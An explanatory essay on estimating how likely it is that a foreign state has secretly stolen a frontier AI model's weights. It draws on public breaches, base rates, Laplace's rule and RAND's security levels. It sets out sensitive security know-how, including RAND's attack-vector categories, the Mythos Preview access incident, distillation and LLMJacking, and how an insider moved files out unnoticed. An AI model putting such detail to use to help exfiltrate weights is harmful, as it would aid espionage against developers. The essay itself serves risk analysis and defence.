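# Estimating the probability that a frontier AI model has already been stolen

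## What an undetected theft of model weights is

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the model predicts text and solves problems well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep their weights secret and sell access to the models' answers.

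A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, whether or not its developer has released it. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting model is a set of files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes the weights as the end product of a laboratory's entire investment and argues that an adversary who stole them could erase years of technological advantage.

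A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original files in place, and the model keeps answering customers as usual. The developer can learn of the theft only from evidence such as an odd transfer in the network logs, a tip from an informer, or a copy of the model on someone else's machines. Without such evidence, the developer can't tell whether its weights are secure or a foreign state took its best model a year ago. Anyone whose plans depend on a lead over foreign rivals therefore needs to estimate the probability that an undetected theft has occurred.

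### The proposition

The question "Has the model been stolen?" is too vague to assign a probability to, because it doesn't specify which model, who holds it, by what date, or who is unaware of the theft. An imaginary developer will serve as a worked example. The proposition is that on 1 December 2026, at least one foreign state holds a complete, usable copy of the weights of the developer's most capable model, and nobody at the developer knows it.

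Each part of that sentence affects the estimate. The most capable model may be one that only the developer's own staff use. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), stealing such a model is likely no easier than stealing a publicly deployed one, and possibly harder. A plausible reason is that a model serving millions of customers is stored on more machines in more places. An estimate for the public model may therefore be too high for the internal one, so a developer with both should estimate each separately.

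The probability of an undetected theft depends on who counts as a holder of the weights. "Any foreign state" is at least as probable as any single state on the list, and "any outsider", which includes criminals and rival companies, is more probable still. The general definition covers all outsiders, but the worked example covers only states. In that example, if a criminal group stole the weights and sold them to a government, the theft would count from the day of the sale.

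The probability that some state has ever obtained a copy of a particular model can only rise over time, because nobody can recall a copy. Bengio and colleagues make this point about weights that developers release on purpose, and it applies equally to stolen ones. The probability starts over with each new flagship model, although an intruder who is still inside the network could copy the new model on its first day.

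"Complete, usable" excludes failed break-ins and thefts of only part of the files. The thief must also know how the weights fit together and have the chips to run them. The developer "knows" once it has concluded that somebody took a copy, so an engineer's suspicion about an unexplained log entry does not count.

### What else people call stealing a model

Press reports often use the word "theft" for three other things, and a count that includes them will badly overstate how often model weights are stolen.

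Distillation is training a model on another model's answers. The copier sends the original many questions and trains on the replies, producing an imitation with some of the original's abilities. The weights never leave the developer. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since 2024. A rival's sudden improvement is therefore hard to treat as evidence of weight theft, because distillation could also explain it.

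Unauthorised use means running the model through its normal interface on someone else's account. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes a criminal trade that Google investigators call "LLMJacking", in which hackers steal a company's credentials for a model and resell the access. The investigators saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut the intruders off. A developer can revoke a stolen credential, monitor what its holder asks and refuse dangerous requests. It can do none of this once a foreign state has a copy of the model on its own computers, and the state can also retrain that copy to remove its safeguards.

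Research ideas can also be stolen, including a model's design, its training recipe and the list of experiments that failed. A rival with these ideas still has to pay for its own training run, but the ideas carry over to the next model, so their theft can shorten a developer's lead even when the weights are safe.

### Who knows about it

A theft of model weights may be unknown to both the developer and its government, known to at least one of them but not disclosed, or public.

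The middle case covers two different situations. If the developer knows and keeps quiet, the theft is secret from the public but no longer undetected in the sense used here. If an intelligence agency knows, perhaps from spying on the thief, but has not told the developer, the theft is still undetected from the developer's side. An agency can have good reasons for holding back, such as protecting its source. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers lack the access to classified threat intelligence that governments have, so governments could know much more than developers do.

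Outsiders know only about thefts that have been made public, so a researcher who writes that no frontier model has ever been stolen can at most claim that nobody has announced a theft.

### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft as of December 2025. They mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

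Weights have also leaked in other ways. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. In both cases the developer had already shared the files outside the company. Both leaks became known immediately because the leaker published the files, which a spy service would have no reason to do. The cases show that weights are easy to pass on, but they are little evidence of how often states steal them.

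The break-in at OpenAI in early 2023 was closer to espionage, because the hacker stole research ideas rather than model weights. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker had got into the company's internal messaging and taken details from employees' discussions of its technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion about fifteen months after the staff did.

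On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because of the model's ability to attack software (The Next Web). According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum got access the same day and used the model regularly afterwards, though not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group still had access when Bloomberg broke the story two weeks after the announcement.

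Anthropic answered that it was investigating and had no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond the vendor's environment. This makes theft of the weights unlikely, since people who reach a model through a vendor normally get only its answers. But the reply does not mention weights, and "no evidence of an effect on core systems" is a weaker claim than "nobody copied the weights". The case belongs under unauthorised use. It also raises doubts about detection, because outsiders used one of the most closely restricted models in the world for two weeks, and it is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether the company had noticed before a reporter asked.

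The nearest thing to a confirmed weight theft since December 2025 happened at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other firms. Fireworks discovered a break-in on 6 October 2026. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) recounts that the company's first notice, three days later, reported no sign that model data had leaked. On 9 November the company issued a longer list, which included "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Fireworks blamed a criminal group for the early October break-in, in which the intruders used internal company credentials to get into customer accounts. In a separate incident on 23 and 24 October, attackers reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider.

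Unfinished models belonging to a hosting company's customers fall well short of a frontier developer's flagship, and no theft of a flagship appears to have been publicly reported by early December 2026. Fireworks knew it had an intruder and had hired outside investigators, but it still took a month to announce that models were among the material affected. Its customers learned later than it did. Greig reports that the software company Notion heard of the incident on 2 November and learned only on 6 November that the attackers might have reached customer data. A developer that keeps weights on a supplier's machines may not learn of a theft until the supplier discovers it.

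### The probabilities involved

Suppose police find a skimmer, a device that copies bank cards, on a petrol pump. It copied the cards of 10 of the 100 customers who paid there that week. That 10% is a base rate, which is how often an event happens in a defined group of comparable cases. The week's customers at that pump are the group, or reference class. A customer who knows nothing else should start with a 10% probability that their card was copied, which is the prior.

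Now suppose thieves use eight out of every ten copied cards within a month, and this customer, who has had the card the whole time, gets a clean statement for the month. Of the original 100 customers, 92 have clean statements, 90 because nobody copied their cards and two because the thieves haven't used the copies yet. The chance that thieves copied this customer's card is now 2 in 92, or about 2%. This is the posterior, the probability after accounting for the new evidence.

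The same arithmetic works for weights. Give the imaginary developer a prior of 20% that a foreign state has stolen its best model, and suppose that 75% of such thefts would still be unknown to the victim today. Call the prior *p* and the undetected share *s*. Both values are invented, to show how the pieces fit. Three probabilities follow, and people confuse them easily:

- The probability of a theft is *p*, or 20%.
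- The probability of a theft that is also undetected is *p* × *s*, or 15%.
- The probability of a theft, given that the developer has detected none, is *ps* / (1 − *p* + *ps*), which is 0.15 / 0.95, or about 16%.

The 15% is a forecast made before asking the developer whether it has found a theft. If the developer says no, the probability becomes 16%, because that answer rules out the cases in which the developer detected a theft, and the probabilities of the remaining cases must add up to 100%. The formula assumes that developers never announce a theft that did not happen.

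"None detected" also depends on who is looking. Imagine 100 developers in this position and divide them up by who knows what, again with invented numbers:

| Situation | Developers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No theft | 80 |
| Theft, and nobody on the victim's side knows | 10 |
| Theft, and only an intelligence agency knows | 5 |
| Theft, and the developer knows but keeps quiet | 3 |
| Theft, and it is public | 2 |

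An outsider who has read of no theft at a given developer can rule out only the two public cases. That leaves 98 developers, of which 18, or about 18%, have had weights stolen. The developer itself, having found nothing, can also rule out the three cases that a victim would keep quiet about, which gives the 16% above. An agency that has its own sources, and hears from developers about whatever they find, is left with 10 cases in 90, or 11%. All three have reasoned correctly, but from different information. The outsider's figure includes thefts that the developer would already have discovered, while the agency's excludes some that the developer doesn't know about.

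The agency's figure depends on developers reporting what they find, and OpenAI did not tell the FBI about its 2023 breach. If the three quiet victims also keep their discoveries from the agency, it is left with 13 cases in 93 and should estimate 14%.

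## How often states break into well-defended organisations

A base rate for state intrusions requires the number of successful break-ins, the number of organisations that a state might have broken into, and the length of the period. The customer at the petrol pump could start from 10% because somebody had the same three figures: ten copied cards, 100 customers and one week.

To estimate the risk to an AI developer, the useful figure is the share of comparable organisations that a state breaks into in a year, however many tries it takes. A list of famous breaches can't provide this, because it leaves out the organisations that states targeted without success. Six known breaches could come from six targets or 6,000, which would make the success rate 100% or 0.1%. Counting attempts doesn't help much, because a state loses little when one fails. It can send a thousand booby-trapped emails to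 one company and needs only one employee to open one of them.

### Six famous intrusions

The famous cases at least show what states can take from organisations that have good reasons to protect themselves, and how the victims found out.

| Victim | State blamed | What the intruders took | Time before discovery | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and other companies, 2009 (Operation Aurora) | China | Trade secrets, reportedly including code for Google's login system | About six months | Google |
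| US Office of Personnel Management, 2014–15 | China | Background-check records on 21.5 million people | About 11 months | The agency's own security team |
| Customers of SolarWinds, 2020 | Russia | Government email, a security company's hacking tools | About nine months | FireEye, one of the victims |
| Microsoft and its email customers, 2023 | China | A signing key, and email from 22 organisations | At least six weeks for the email, unknown for the key | The US State Department |
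| Microsoft, 2023–24 | Russia | Executives' email, then source code | Six to seven weeks | Microsoft |
| US phone companies, up to 2024 (Salt Typhoon) | China | Call records, some calls and texts, data on police wiretaps | Probably more than a year | US government investigators |

The theft of Microsoft's signing key is the closest of these to a theft of weights. The key was a secret code that Microsoft used to sign the digital passes that let people into their email, so anyone who had it could make their own passes. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, a Chinese group called Storm-0558 used the key to open the mailboxes of the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing, among others. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft did not notice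 the intrusion. The State Department detected it on 15 June 2023 through an alarm it had built on an access log, which Microsoft offered only to customers who paid for a premium service.

Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the group got the key, including an insider and a secret quantum computer. Nine months later, it still did not know how or when the theft happened, or whether the group had taken other keys. The theft was discovered only because the group used the key to get into other people's mail, where a customer could see the activity. A developer would have no similar chance to notice a state running stolen weights on its own machines.

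The Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the files of US government employees, found an intruder in March 2014 and watched it for two months before removing it. A congressional investigation later established that a second intruder had entered in May 2014 with a contractor's password. The second intruder stayed and copied the background checks. The agency did not have strong security, though it had every reason to, and its inspector general had criticised its security for years.

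In the SolarWinds case, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in an update to widely used network software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own tools, which is how the other victims learned of it. Microsoft's second intrusion, which the company disclosed in January 2024, began much more crudely, when a Russian state group guessed the password of an old test account and used it to get into senior executives' email.

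### A rate from a closed list

To calculate how often organisations are broken into, investigators have to choose which ones to study before looking for break-ins. The US Senate came close to doing this in 2013, when it examined the companies that work for US Transportation Command, the part of the American military that moves troops and equipment. These include private airlines, shipping lines and computer-services firms, and more than 80 of them had contracts that required them to report intrusions.

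The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* found at least 20 successful intrusions in the year from June 2012 by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, patient attackers who usually work for governments. Investigators attributed all 20 to China.

Twenty intrusions among 80 companies is 0.25 per company per year. The chance that a given company was broken into was lower than 25%, because some companies had several intrusions. One Pentagon office, the Defense Cyber Crime Center, knew of ten intrusions at six contractors. If that ratio held for all 20, the attackers got into about 12 companies, or 15% of the 80.

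The 15% figure is rough. The committee does not state that every victim was one of the 80-odd companies with the reporting clause, and a longer list of contractors would lower the rate. But "at least 20" is a minimum, so the rate could also be higher. The committee also questioned 11 of the contractors directly. Eight knew of no intrusions in roughly the first half of 2013. The other three reported 32, including 24 at one computer-services firm. Investigators linked 11 of the 32 intrusions to China, so up to three of the 11 companies (27%) knew of a state-linked intruder in little more than half a year. The sample is tiny and hand-picked, but it does not suggest that 15% a year is too high.

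The chance of at least one break-in grows over a model's life. At a rate of 15% a year, it is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%, over two years.

### How the reference class changes the answer

Large technology companies seem more like an AI laboratory than airlines and shipping lines do, and they have much stronger security. The five biggest in the US (Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) provide 80 company-years of data from 2009 to 2024. The public record for that period contains at least four state intrusions into their internal networks. One was at Google in 2009 and three were at Microsoft: in 2020, when the SolarWinds intruders viewed its source code; in 2021, when Storm-0558 got in through the compromised device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought; and in 2023–24. This count treats the theft of Microsoft's signing key as part of the 2021 break-in. Microsoft suspects the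 two are linked, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found that the company had no specific evidence for this. Four intrusions in 80 company-years is a rate of 5% per company per year.

A third option is to use only organisations that a state ranks among its top priorities. The three national mobile carriers were such targets during Salt Typhoon. AT&T and Verizon acknowledged intrusions, while T-Mobile reported that it had stopped the attackers before they reached customers' data. Two breaches among three carriers over about two years imply an annual probability of a breach of roughly 40% for each carrier.

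| Reference class | Organisations entered | Exposure | Rough chance per organisation per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest US technology companies, 2009–2024 | 4 intrusions | 80 company-years | 5% |
| Contractors of US Transportation Command, 2012–13 | About 12 companies | 80 company-years | 15% |
| Three national US mobile carriers, around 2023–24 | 2 companies | About two years each | 40% |

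The figure for phone companies is the least reliable because the reasoning behind it is partly circular. Outsiders' main evidence that China prioritised these companies is that it broke into them. Someone who had seen China's target list, perhaps an intelligence agency, could calculate the rate properly.

The 5% is an average, and the rate varied a lot between companies. Microsoft had three known intrusions in 16 years, or 19% a year, while the other four companies had one in 64 company-years, or 1.6%. Microsoft may have had weaker security, as the Board concluded about its handling of keys. It also runs the email of much of the US government, which makes it more interesting to spies.

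The SolarWinds breach suggests that an AI developer's risk depends a lot on how badly a foreign state wants what the developer has. About 18,000 organisations had the back door installed, and the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders went on to exploit, or about 0.6% of the total. The rest were also open to attack, but the Russians mostly left them alone.

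### Do states want what AI laboratories have?

They do, although most of the evidence concerns something other than weights.

The firmest case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a federal jury in San Francisco convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, said he took over 500 documents, and prosecutors later raised the number of files above 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips and the supercomputers it builds from them. According to the indictment, Ding pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He began in May 2022, and Google did not discover the main uploads until he was leaving the company about a year and a half later. Economic espionage under US law requires an intention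 to benefit a foreign government, but the government need not have asked for the theft. The conviction is therefore better evidence of what an insider can do than of what Beijing ordered.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, over a recording device hidden in a company conference room. ABC News reports in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) that the device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that the Justice Department alleges the engineer was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. No court has yet tested the charges. If they hold up, the list of states to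 worry about extends beyond China and Russia.

Ding and the OpenAI engineer already worked at their companies, so neither needed to break in. A rate based on network intrusions excludes the risk from insiders like them, which a developer has to add separately.

The NSA, CISA and FBI's September 2026 warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, describes copying from American models as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government was likely aware of it. That shows demand for the models' capabilities, which could be a motive for stealing the weights. But a company that can get much of the value by asking a model questions through an ordinary account has less need to attempt a risky theft.

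Developers are also hiring more counterintelligence staff. Ma cites figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs, showing that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Anthropic also told investors, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that people have applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expects more to do so.

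The hiring is evidence of what the companies fear, and they know more about attacks on themselves than outsiders do. But both companies have grown quickly and would have hired more security staff anyway. Some false applicants may also be after a salary, as North Korean IT workers at other technology companies have been, and neither the hiring nor the false applications show how often attackers succeed.

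The evidence suggests that a leading AI developer should not be treated as an average technology company. It is closer to the phone carriers in how attractive it is to a foreign state, and its defences are probably no better than Google's or Microsoft's. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five levels. A yearly break-in rate between the contractors' 15% and the carriers' 40% therefore seems more defensible than 5%.

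### Estimating from no cases at all

A different approach counts thefts of frontier weights instead of break-ins. The public count is zero, so the estimated rate would also be zero, but a few years without a known theft can't show that theft is impossible.

Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way round this in the eighteenth century. If something has happened *k* times in *n* trials, his rule puts the probability that it will happen in the next trial at (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The rule assumes that, before seeing the record, every rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. It then averages the possible rates, weighting each by how well it predicts the record.

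Suppose five developers have had models worth stealing since the start of 2023. By the end of 2026, that makes 20 developer-years with no known theft, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a theft probability of 1/22, or about 4.5%, per developer per year. Counting in months gives a similar result, since 240 developer-months give 1/242 per month, or about 4.8% per year.

The starting assumption matters more. A common alternative, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds half a success and half a failure instead of one of each, which gives 0.5/21, or 2.4%. With no cases in the record, we can't tell which is right. The true rate could also be much higher, since a rate of 14% a year would still produce no cases in 20 developer-years about one time in 20. The choice of assumption matters less when there are more cases. For the five technology companies, Laplace's rule turns 4/80 into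 5/82, so 5% becomes 6%.

The rule also treats developer-years as interchangeable and independent trials, but they are neither. A model from 2023 is a much less valuable target than one from 2026, and a state that has learnt to get into one laboratory will probably find the next one easier.

### Intrusions that nobody reports

All of these rates are based on break-ins that were discovered and disclosed. Operation Aurora hit Google and more than two dozen other companies. According to the account that the Cyber Safety Review Board cites, Google was the only one to confirm that it was a victim and publicly blame China. US Transportation Command knew of only two of the 20 or more state intrusions at its contractors, although the FBI or another government agency knew of nearly all of them. In October 2013 the Washington Post used documents from Edward Snowden to reveal that American and British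 intelligence had been copying traffic on the private links between Google's data centres, which a count of intrusions at Google a year earlier would have missed.

Ladish (2024) goes further in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, claiming that victims never detect most state attacks. His evidence is that most of the targets listed in leaked NSA records have never been publicly identified as victims. He may well be right, but this evidence doesn't establish it, because some targets may have found the intruder and said nothing, and the NSA may never have got into others.

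Under-reporting weakens the estimate from zero cases more than any other problem. The 4.5% figure is based on the assumption that every theft becomes public. If only one theft in four did, the same calculation would give about 18% a year. In the worked example, the imaginary developer's figures have only two thefts in 20 becoming public, which would give about 34%. Laplace's starting assumption has an average of 50% before any data is added. So if nine thefts in ten stay hidden, four years without a publicly known theft at five companies would lower the estimate only from 50% to 34%, and most of that estimate would still come from the starting assumption.

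### Famous victims

Choosing cases because they are well known causes the opposite error. Successful and embarrassing break-ins get official inquiries and long newspaper articles. Nobody publishes an inquiry into a failed attempt, and few people remember T-Mobile's part in Salt Typhoon. An estimate extrapolated from the six intrusions in the table will therefore be too high.

This problem affects the three rates to different degrees. The Senate committee chose Transportation Command for its military importance, before it knew how many contractors had been victims, so its list is largely unaffected. The five technology companies are on their list because of their size. The carriers are on theirs because of a famous breach, so their 40% rate is probably too high. Under-reporting biases all three rates downward, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

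### Getting in and getting the weights

An intruder can break into an organisation without stealing what it guards most closely. The hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023 never reached the models. One of the contractors told the Senate committee that its intrusions had stayed on a single device and caused no loss of data.

State intruders do sometimes get the most guarded asset, as they did with the signing key and the background checks. In 2011 intruders stole from the security company RSA the secret keys behind its SecurID login tokens, which tens of millions of people used. Industry researchers connect that theft to Storm-0558 too, and Google's investigators found that the group behind Aurora had searched for where companies keep their login keys. So at least one Chinese group has spent more than a decade looking for this kind of asset. Still, these cases are famous partly because the intruders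 got so far, so the share of ordinary state break-ins that end this way must be lower than they suggest. Model weights are also much larger than a key, and a transfer of terabytes is easier to detect.

For the imaginary developer, the prior is the chance that a state breaks in during the model's life, multiplied by the chance that an intruder then steals the weights. If the model has existed for a year and we assign the second step an invented probability of one in two, the carriers' 40% rate gives the 20% prior used in the worked example. The contractors' rate would give 7.5% and the technology companies' rate 2.5%, so the choice of reference class alone can change the prior by a factor of eight. RAND's judgements about which attackers can defeat which defences offer a better basis for estimating the second step than this invented probability.

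### Whether AI has made the old rates obsolete

The break-ins used to estimate these rates happened when people found most software flaws by hand. AI models such as Claude Mythos Preview can now do much of that work.

Ladish explains that the old rates were not higher because advanced states, though able to get into almost any target, had to ration their attacks. An unknown flaw could cost millions of dollars to find, and each use risked showing the defenders what to fix. If AI makes new flaws cheap to find, a state can attack more organisations and accept that defenders will sometimes fix a flaw it was using. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, argues that AI is also making Chinese attacks harder to detect, in which case fewer of them would appear in future counts.

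Defenders can run the same tools on their own software and fix the flaws first. AI laboratories are unusually well placed to do this because they have the strongest models before anyone else, unless one has been stolen. OpenAI says it used its own models to analyse the hidden recorder and work out which employee had planted it. But finding a flaw helps a defender only if they then repair it on every machine, because an attacker needs just one that still has it.

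States have long stored encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (December 2026) reported that unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects information online. If a developer once sent its weights over a link with a vulnerable form of encryption, and a state recorded the transfer, the state could decrypt the weights years later without a new break-in.

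None of this clearly shows whether AI has raised or lowered the rate, so it makes sense to widen the range of the estimate. A developer that starts from 15% a year, and thinks AI could have halved or doubled the rate since, should use a range of 7.5% to 30%.

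## What RAND's security levels imply about the chance of theft

Break-in rates don't measure how likely an intruder is to get past the defences around the weights themselves. The most detailed public attempt to match attackers with those defences is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American research organisation that does a lot of work on national security. Journalists, AI companies and former officials now use the report's five security levels as shorthand for how well a laboratory protects its models. RAND did not attach a probability of theft to any level, so estimating one requires further assumptions.

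### How RAND built the framework

Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six security specialists from government, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. With their help, and from public records of past attacks, the authors compiled 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, which they call attack vectors. These fall into nine categories:

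- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- going around the main security system, for example through a less protected copy of the weights
- attacks specific to AI systems
- reaching data or networks by difficult routes, such as wiretaps
- getting physical access to machines
- attacking suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

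The AI-specific category includes distillation, because RAND was interested in any way of copying a model. Distillation doesn't count towards the imaginary developer's probability.

RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop operations in the class with the same number.

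| Level | Whom it should stop | Rough upper limit of the operation | RAND's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 | "can likely thwart" |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | "can likely thwart most" |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or an employee with access | "can likely thwart" |
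| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states (OC4) | 100 people, a year, $10 million | "can likely thwart most" |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" |

The promises are weaker than they look. RAND doesn't give a number for "likely", a word that American intelligence analysts use for probabilities of 55% to 80%. "Most" can mean anything more than half. A laboratory could stop 60 out of 100 standard state operations, lose its weights to the other 40, and still meet the definition of SL4. The SL5 promise is only that somebody could plausibly claim the system works, and SL3 includes no promise about states.

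Each level also has a benchmark, a list of measures that a laboratory at that level should have in place. The SL3 list includes two independent layers of security, the SL4 list four and the SL5 list eight. RAND presents the lists as estimates of the minimum, so a laboratory could complete the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a crime syndicate.

### What the feasibility scores measure

*Securing AI Model Weights* also gives the experts' estimates of how feasible each of the 38 attacks is for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. Planting a spy as a job candidate, for example, scores 1 for crime syndicates, 3 for a standard state operation and 5 for a top-priority state operation (OC5). Twenty of the 38 attacks score 5 for OC5, but a military takeover scores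 only 2.

Each of RAND's scores is the chance that one operation, against an average technology company with SL1 security, succeeds at a step that helps it towards the weights. An intruder who takes over a random laptop with no useful permissions has succeeded only if they can move on from it to something closer to the weights, though they don't have to reach the weights themselves. The 20 scores above 80% for a determined state therefore don't mean that it has 20 ways to steal a model, each with a better than 80% chance of working.

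A theft usually takes several such steps. If it takes four in a row, the whole chain works 41% of the time (0.8⁴) when each step works 80% of the time, and 13% of the time when each step works 60% of the time. Attackers can also try more than one route. With three separate chains that each have a 13% chance, the chance that at least one works is 34%. So the same scores are consistent with a low or a high chance of theft, depending on the number of steps and routes, which RAND did not estimate.

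A laboratory at SL3 also has much stronger defences than the SL1 company the experts had in mind, so most of the attacks should be harder there. The experts assumed a stronger defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, only when scoring an attack meant to defeat it. RAND did not publish scores for an SL3 target.

RAND used the scores to help decide which measures belong at which level, and this leaves gaps. It generally put a measure at the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 for the attack the measure counters. Planting a job candidate scores 1 for OC3, so measures against it can wait until SL4, even though a score of 1 could mean a chance as high as 20%. This gap may matter in practice, because Anthropic has told investors that people apply for jobs there under false identities.

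### Disagreement about the strongest attackers

The scores are rough averages of the experts' opinions. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. RAND reports that the experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, the only classes that matter for theft by a state. One likely reason is that most of the evidence about state operations is classified, and only six of the 32 experts worked in government.

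They were just as divided about defences. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. State hackers' theft of a signing key from Microsoft counts against the optimistic view, though nobody seems to have rated Microsoft on RAND's scale. The pessimistic view is hard to test because the public knows of very few OC5 operations. RAND thinks its scores may be too low, partly because most advanced state operations never become public.

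An average score hides how much the experts disagree. A score of 3 could mean that every expert puts the chance at about 50%, or that half of them put it at 10% and the other half at 90%.

### Where the laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the story. Brianna Rosen, formerly of the National Security Council, has examined both companies' security and told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the rating applies to the companies, not particular models. A company might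 guard its best model more closely than the rating suggests.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the rating's precision, because RAND's SL3 list includes strict control over who can use the weights and two independent layers of protection, and an outsider can't easily check either. But an outsider can miss weaknesses as well as strengths, so the objection doesn't show that the true level is higher.

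Anthropic's own description of its security is better evidence, because the company has no reason to make itself look weak. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, says that Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, or state hackers who combine several newly found zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, is currently secure against these attackers.

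RAND's SL3 requires protection against insiders, including senior researchers. If Anthropic doesn't claim to stop sophisticated insiders, its own account supports Rosen's view that its security falls a little short of SL3.

Out-of-scope attacks still face defenses. The risk report lists ten controls, including approval by two people before anyone can access the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the network. With a limit of ten megabits per second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take more than 18 days, which gives the company time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful, while others thought they wouldn't work and would get in the way of legitimate use. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't identify which six.

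The risk report also states that nobody accessed the model's weights during the Mythos Preview incident of April 2026, when outsiders used the model for about two weeks. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned the weights. According to the report, the intruders got an access key through a flaw in a data-collection platform, and Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

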